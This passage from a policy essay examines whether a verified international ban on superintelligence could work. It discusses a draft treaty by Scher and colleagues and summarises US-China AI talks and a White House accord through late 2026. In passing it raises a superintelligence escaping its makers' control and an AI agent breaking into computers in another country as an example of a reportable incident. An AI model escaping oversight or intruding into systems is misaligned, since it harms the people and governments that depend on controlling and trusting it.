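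Earlier bans mostly did not involve a shared danger. A secret stock of anthrax mainly threatens other countries, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would also threaten its makers. If every government were certain of this, none would want to cheat. Inspections are needed because governments are unsure how large the danger is.

Suppose a government values winning the race at 10 and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. It would rather nobody built the system if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 9%, and would want to build it otherwise. The figure of 10% that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts is close to this invented threshold, so governments that disagree only slightly about the danger could reach opposite conclusions. A government that expects a rival to go ahead anyway faces the danger whether or not it holds back, which gives it a reason to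 try to build the system first.

The value governments place on AI is the condition that counts most heavily against a ban. The United States gave up biological weapons when almost none of its officials wanted them. Officials in Washington and Beijing want AI for their armies and their economies, and Trump has called it "almost completely good". Scher and colleagues answer that leaders would change their minds if they understood the risk, and that countries could keep using existing models. Keeping those models would reduce what countries give up in a halt, though much of what governments value is the AI they expect to have later. The case histories offer little help in judging the prediction that leaders would change their minds, because none of the governments studied gave up something it valued this much because of a danger nobody had yet seen.

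Civilian use makes inspections more sensitive. Vaynman and Volpe would expect AI to be a hard case because it is difficult to classify and used almost everywhere. The draft makes this easier by regulating data centres instead of uses. But a company that trained a medium-sized model would have to show American and Chinese inspectors all its code and training data. The draft forbids inspectors to remove storage devices, but they could still remember what they saw.

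Under the draft treaty, armies and intelligence agencies could have less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. This makes the treaty easier for them to accept, but a cheating government could hide banned AI work at those sites. Scher and colleagues recognise that states could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they argue that a few people in control of a superintelligence would threaten freedom more.

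Research is hard to restrict because it needs little equipment, and the better methods it produces reduce the amount of computing needed for advanced AI. An AI researcher needs much less equipment than a nuclear engineer, and 16 unmonitored chips are enough for many experiments. Besides interviews and whistleblowers, the draft treaty relies on cutting off funding and publication, because most researchers want a legal career. This would probably slow public research considerably, but it would do less about a secret state laboratory, whose staff would have legal careers and their government's protection.

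The draft also assumes that existing AI systems cannot do much of this research themselves. Scher and colleagues made that judgement in August 2025, and models have become much more capable since. The researchers warn that once AI systems can do much of this research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as what they train, which would be more intrusive and might not work.

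The last difficulty is how much a country could gain by cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal cannot last if a violator is likely enough to succeed before others react, even if they are certain to detect the violation. A government that expelled inspectors would already have its chips and data centres. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would give other countries perhaps a decade to respond, but Scher and colleagues reject this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. They instead propose gathering chips where other countries could disable them, limiting yearly production if necessary, and relying on strong verification and political will.

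Those measures might stop a small country. If the United States or China openly broke the agreement, the other would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power's data centres and joining the race. Mutual fear might be enough to deter both from breaking it, as it has helped to prevent nuclear war, but inspections would add little to that deterrence.

### What governments had agreed by late November 2026

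At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments used nearly identical wording, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The announcement did not give a starting date for the channel, define an incident or specify what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

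Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said an early use of the channel might be to report an AI agent that had broken into computers in the other country. He pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report such events. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the modest results in September might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

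The dialogue was due to meet again in November. Around 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an account of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither government appears to have published results from a separate November session. When the leaders met in Shenzhen, they reached the spoken understanding on military AI and, by China's account, promised more cooperation, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

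Days before that meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. Chips are both the most promising means of verifying a treaty and a main source of conflict between the two countries. The draft would presume approval for chip sales between members, which would give China a reason to join but require the United States to give up its policy of holding China back. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

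In the United States, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

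Neither the dialogue nor the accord limits how large a model anyone may train, restricts research, lets one country inspect another's data centres, or sets penalties. Scher and colleagues would begin with confidence-building and transparency, so a working incident channel and regular audits could become early steps towards their treaty. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed SALT I.

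Trump has ruled out going much further, at least for now. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, but this does not commit it to a halt. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative in Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.
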